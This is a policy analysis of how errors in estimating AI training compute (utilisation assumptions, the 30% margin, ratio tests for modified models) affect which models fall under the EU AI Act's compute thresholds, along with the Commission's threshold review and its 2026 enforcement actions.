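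Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the architecture-based shortcut. An outsider who knew the exact accelerator-hours and used the correct peak throughput, but assumed 50% utilisation where Beam achieved 18%, would estimate 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This error is larger than the one in the 1,024-chip example, even though none of it comes from unused reservations.

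Nvidia's figures show that even experienced companies can have low utilisation. Pedersen and colleagues consider 35% to 50% healthy for training, but the average across several of Nvidia's large internal clusters was about 20%. That average covers many jobs of different sizes, and a run costing tens of millions of dollars would justify much more work on efficiency. The 35% that one research group achieved on 1,024 GPUs may be closer to what a carefully tuned run can reach. Still, the evidence gives no reason to treat 50% as typical, even for large runs.

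Reinforcement learning could widen the gap further. Reflection trained Beam this way on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for four weeks, or about 7.1 million accelerator-hours. The model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks and learned from the results. Generating text one token at a time tends to depend more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so chips that spend much of their time on it may have lower utilisation than in pre-training. A developer that applied its pre-training utilisation figure to these hours could considerably overstate the compute used. Measuring utilisation separately for each stage, or counting the tokens that the model generated and learned from, would give a better estimate.

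Many operators do not yet have the figures to do this. When Nvidia reviewed its own clusters, only about 20% of GPU-hours had MFU data, because developers had to add the calculation to each training program themselves. For the rest, Nvidia knew how long it had allocated the chips but not how many operations they had performed.

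## Whether reporting errors change which models are regulated

An error in a compute total changes a developer's legal position only if the true and declared totals fall on opposite sides of a threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, overstating the total by 30% would move a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP above it, but a 30% error in either direction would make no difference for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The effect of errors on regulation therefore depends on how many models are close to a threshold and on what the law requires of their developers.

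### The uncertain range around a threshold

The European Commission sets its error margin at 30% of the reported figure. A model is therefore certain to be below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold only if its developer reports less than about 7.7 × 10²⁴, and certain to be above it only if the developer reports more than about 1.43 × 10²⁵. If the reported figure is between these two values, the model could be on either side of the threshold.

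| Possible error | Reports that could be on either side of 10²⁵ FLOP | Width in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the reported total | 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.43 × 10²⁵ | 0.27 |
| A factor of 1.4 either way | 7.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.29 |
| Assumed utilisation of 50%, true value 20% to 60% | 8.3 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.48 |
| A factor of 2 either way | 5 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.60 |

Erben and colleagues cite the factors of 1.4 and 2 as the average and maximum gaps between estimation methods. Assuming 50% utilisation is more likely to overstate a total than understate it, so that range extends much further above the threshold than below it.

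An outsider's estimate can be off by more than even these ranges allow. For example, assuming 50% utilisation for the pre-training of Reflection's Beam model would give nearly three times its true total, which is close to the EU threshold.

The same arithmetic applies to the other thresholds. Of the eight models that the Commission used to set its threshold of 10²³ FLOP, two have estimates within the 30% range around it, and six have estimates within a factor of two. The estimates cluster there because the Commission chose the threshold to match models of that size. Most of the eight estimates come from token counts and are probably accurate to better than a factor of two. An error also matters less at 10²³, because exceeding that threshold only indicates that a model is general-purpose.

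### What the developer must do with an uncertain total

EU law has no separate category for models in the uncertain range. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their cumulative compute before the main training run and compare it with the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission, giving the total to two significant figures and explaining how it made the estimate. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must monitor its compute throughout the model's life, including any further training after release. A developer that forecasts 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not have to notify the Commission, even though the 30% margin extends to 1.17 × 10²⁵.

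The Commission therefore receives a figure from a developer just above the threshold but not from one just below. It can question an overestimate when the notification arrives, but it may never see an underestimate unless it asks for the documentation.

The margin also lets developers choose between estimates. Suppose a run used 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer's two estimates are 9 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵. Both are within the 30% margin, so a developer that considered the lower one more reliable could report it and avoid the heavier duties. If a developer always reported the lowest estimate within the margin, its effective threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

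A developer that mistakenly reports training compute above the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations takes on duties it could have avoided. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the European Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold. But the developer must provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

If a developer underestimates its training compute and fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine the developer. The duties then apply from the time the model met the legal condition, which may be long before the designation. The Commission has not said whether an honest estimate within the 30% margin would protect a developer from a fine. That defence would be reasonable for a forecast, but weaker if the developer ignored better figures once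 training was under way.

A cautious developer could treat 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP as its own threshold for contacting the AI Office, which encourages informal cooperation during training. A regulator could also require a short notice from every developer above that figure, without imposing the other duties, so that it would know which totals to check more closely.

### The argument from orders of magnitude

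Erben and colleagues argue that thresholds work on a scale of tenfold steps, and give the example of a "200% overestimate" that turns 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP into 4 × 10²⁵. That is actually a 100% overestimate; a 200% overestimate would give 6 × 10²⁵. All three figures are above the EU threshold, so neither overestimate would change the model's classification.

The same doubling would move a model from 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, across the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The thresholds in different laws are ten or a hundred times apart, but a developer compares its total with one threshold at a time. An error changes the result only if it is at least as large as the distance between the true total and that threshold. A developer would have to understate a total of 10²⁶ FLOP tenfold to fall below the EU threshold, but a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ by only 17%.

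The argument is stronger as a claim about risk. Erben and colleagues want thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and a model near 10²⁵ FLOP is unlikely to be one of them. When the EU agreed the AI Act in December 2023, 10²⁵ FLOP was about a fifth of the compute used in that year's largest known training run. The training compute of leading models has since grown four- or fivefold a year. Missing a model near the threshold should therefore pose less of a safety risk than it once did, unless the counting rules have left out much of the compute that made the model capable. The error still matters a lot to the developer, because it determines whether the heavier duties apply.

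### How many models are close

About 30 publicly available models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025, and two had used more than 10²⁶, according to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast how these numbers would grow by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

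The forecast starts with a projection of the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in the median case. It assumes that 30% to 40% of this compute goes into training models for release, and divides that share among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

The forecast does not directly predict how many models the EU will regulate. It includes models that companies may never offer in Europe, and the rules could discourage some releases. But it leaves out companies that modify existing models, and it relies on a database that lists only notable models. Kumar and Manning thought that models released before August 2025 might be exempt, but the Commission's later guidelines give the developers of those models until 2 August 2027 to comply.

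Other projections are even less certain. Erben and colleagues' projections of the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP ranged from 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. There appears to be no reliable public count for late 2026, and no count of models close to either threshold.

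Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 84 models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. In their historical data, the models in each tenfold range of training compute together used about ten times as much compute as those in the range below, which suggests that each range contains a similar number of models. If this pattern held on both sides of the EU threshold and models were spread evenly within each range, a rough estimate is that 23 models would be within 30% of the threshold and 51 within a factor of two.

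Most of the 23 models in the uncertain range would still be classified correctly. If every true total within the 30% margin were equally likely, about six would be on the wrong side of the threshold, a small number compared with the 165 models above it.

A shared error could do more damage than independent errors, which raise some models' totals and lower others, because it shifts every total in the same direction. If every developer doubled its total by assuming too high a utilisation, about 25 models would wrongly appear to exceed the threshold. Regulators may therefore gain more from correcting a bad default value than from asking each developer for slightly more precise figures.

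### When a company modifies another company's model

A company can also become subject to the EU rules by further training a model that someone else developed. In section 3.2 of its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats the modifier as the provider, the company legally responsible for the modified model, if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. This threshold is only indicative, and the modifier's status ultimately depends on whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

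The Commission chose a relative test because the same amount of extra data takes more compute to process on a larger model. A modifier that meets this test must document its changes and the data it used. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties for such models.

The ratio of modification compute to original training compute combines the errors in both totals. If each total is accurate to within 30%, the true ratio can be anywhere from 0.54 (0.7 ÷ 1.3) to 1.86 (1.3 ÷ 0.7) times the reported one. Suppose a company reports using 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The reported ratio is 25%, below the one-third threshold, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 13% to 46%.

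If a reported ratio is between 18% and 62%, the true ratio could therefore be above or below a third. This range spans 0.54 orders of magnitude, twice the width of the range around a fixed threshold. If each total could be wrong by a factor of two, the uncertain range would extend from 8% to 133%.

The errors would cancel out if both companies overstated their totals by the same proportion. That is unlikely, because they use different clusters and often different kinds of training. A modifier that relied mainly on reinforcement learning, for example, might have much lower utilisation than the original developer had in pre-training.

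The modifier may not know the original total at all. If it cannot estimate the total either, the Commission replaces the ratio with a fixed threshold:

| Original model | Modifier becomes the provider above |
|---|---|
| General-purpose with systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Other general-purpose models | A third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The fixed thresholds remove the error in the original total but can change whether a modifier becomes the provider. Suppose the original model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the modification took 5 × 10²⁴. A modifier that knows the original total would calculate a ratio of 10% and remain outside the rules. A modifier that can neither learn nor estimate the total would exceed the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and become the provider.

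An error by the original developer can also affect a company that modifies the model. The fixed threshold for becoming the provider is a hundred times lower if the original model is one without systemic risk. A modification of 10²³ FLOP would therefore make the company the provider if the original model were just below 10²⁵ FLOP, but not if it were just above. An original developer that understated its total compute could avoid the heavier duties itself and cause a small modifier to take on the basic duties for general-purpose models.

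Some difficulties would remain even if the figures were accurate. If one company trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another added 2.5 × 10²⁴, the total would be 1.15 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold of 10²⁵. On a simple reading of the two tests, neither company would have to notify, because the original developer would be below the threshold and the modifier would have added only 28% of the original compute. The Commission could still designate the model.

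Such cases should be uncommon for now, since the Commission expects few modifications to use at least a third of the original model's training compute. It wrote the rule mainly for the future, when it expects companies to use more compute to modify models.

### The review of the EU threshold

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, secondary legislation that it adopts itself. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

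LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists the review among the Commission's priorities for that year. But Bertuzzi found that by April the Commission had not committed to an update. Later coverage of the amended Act and its enforcement mentions no new figure.

Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would move the uncertain range upward but leave it equally wide relative to the threshold. With a 30% error margin, the range would run from 7.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.43 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fewer models would be subject to the rules, but those near the threshold would be larger, so missing one could matter more.

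Erben and colleagues also discuss a threshold that moves with the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning estimate that a median of 14 to 16 new models a year would be within a factor of ten of the largest run, which would give regulators a steadier workload. But an error in the largest run's reported compute would move the threshold for every other developer. As with the modification rule, if both reported totals were off by 30%, the true ratio of a model's compute to the largest run's could be 0.54 to 1.86 times the reported ratio. The leading developer might also have a reason to disclose its total selectively.

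### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum would be €15 million, or 15% of turnover. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate models and require a developer to withdraw a model from the market.

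Amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 did not delay these rules. The amendments also let the AI Office carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Mondaq describes these powers alongside the Office's new responsibility for certain AI systems, so they may not apply to a model developer's training records.

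The AI Office used its power to request information within the first month. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was the first use of the new enforcement powers.

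One set of requests concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other concerned copyright and summaries of training data. More than 30 companies received requests, and cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic among them. The requests come before any formal investigation and do not establish that a company broke the law. On 11 October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

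Neither set of requests was described as an inquiry into training compute. But the Commission could use the same power to ask for a developer's calculations, because it can demand the documentation needed to show compliance. Mondaq notes that developers risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. The Commission would have to decide whether an honest estimate that proved 30% too low counted as incorrect.

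None of these accounts describes an authority publicly contesting a developer's declared compute total. Such a dispute could be private, because the Commission must protect confidential business information and the AI Office encourages developers to resolve problems informally.
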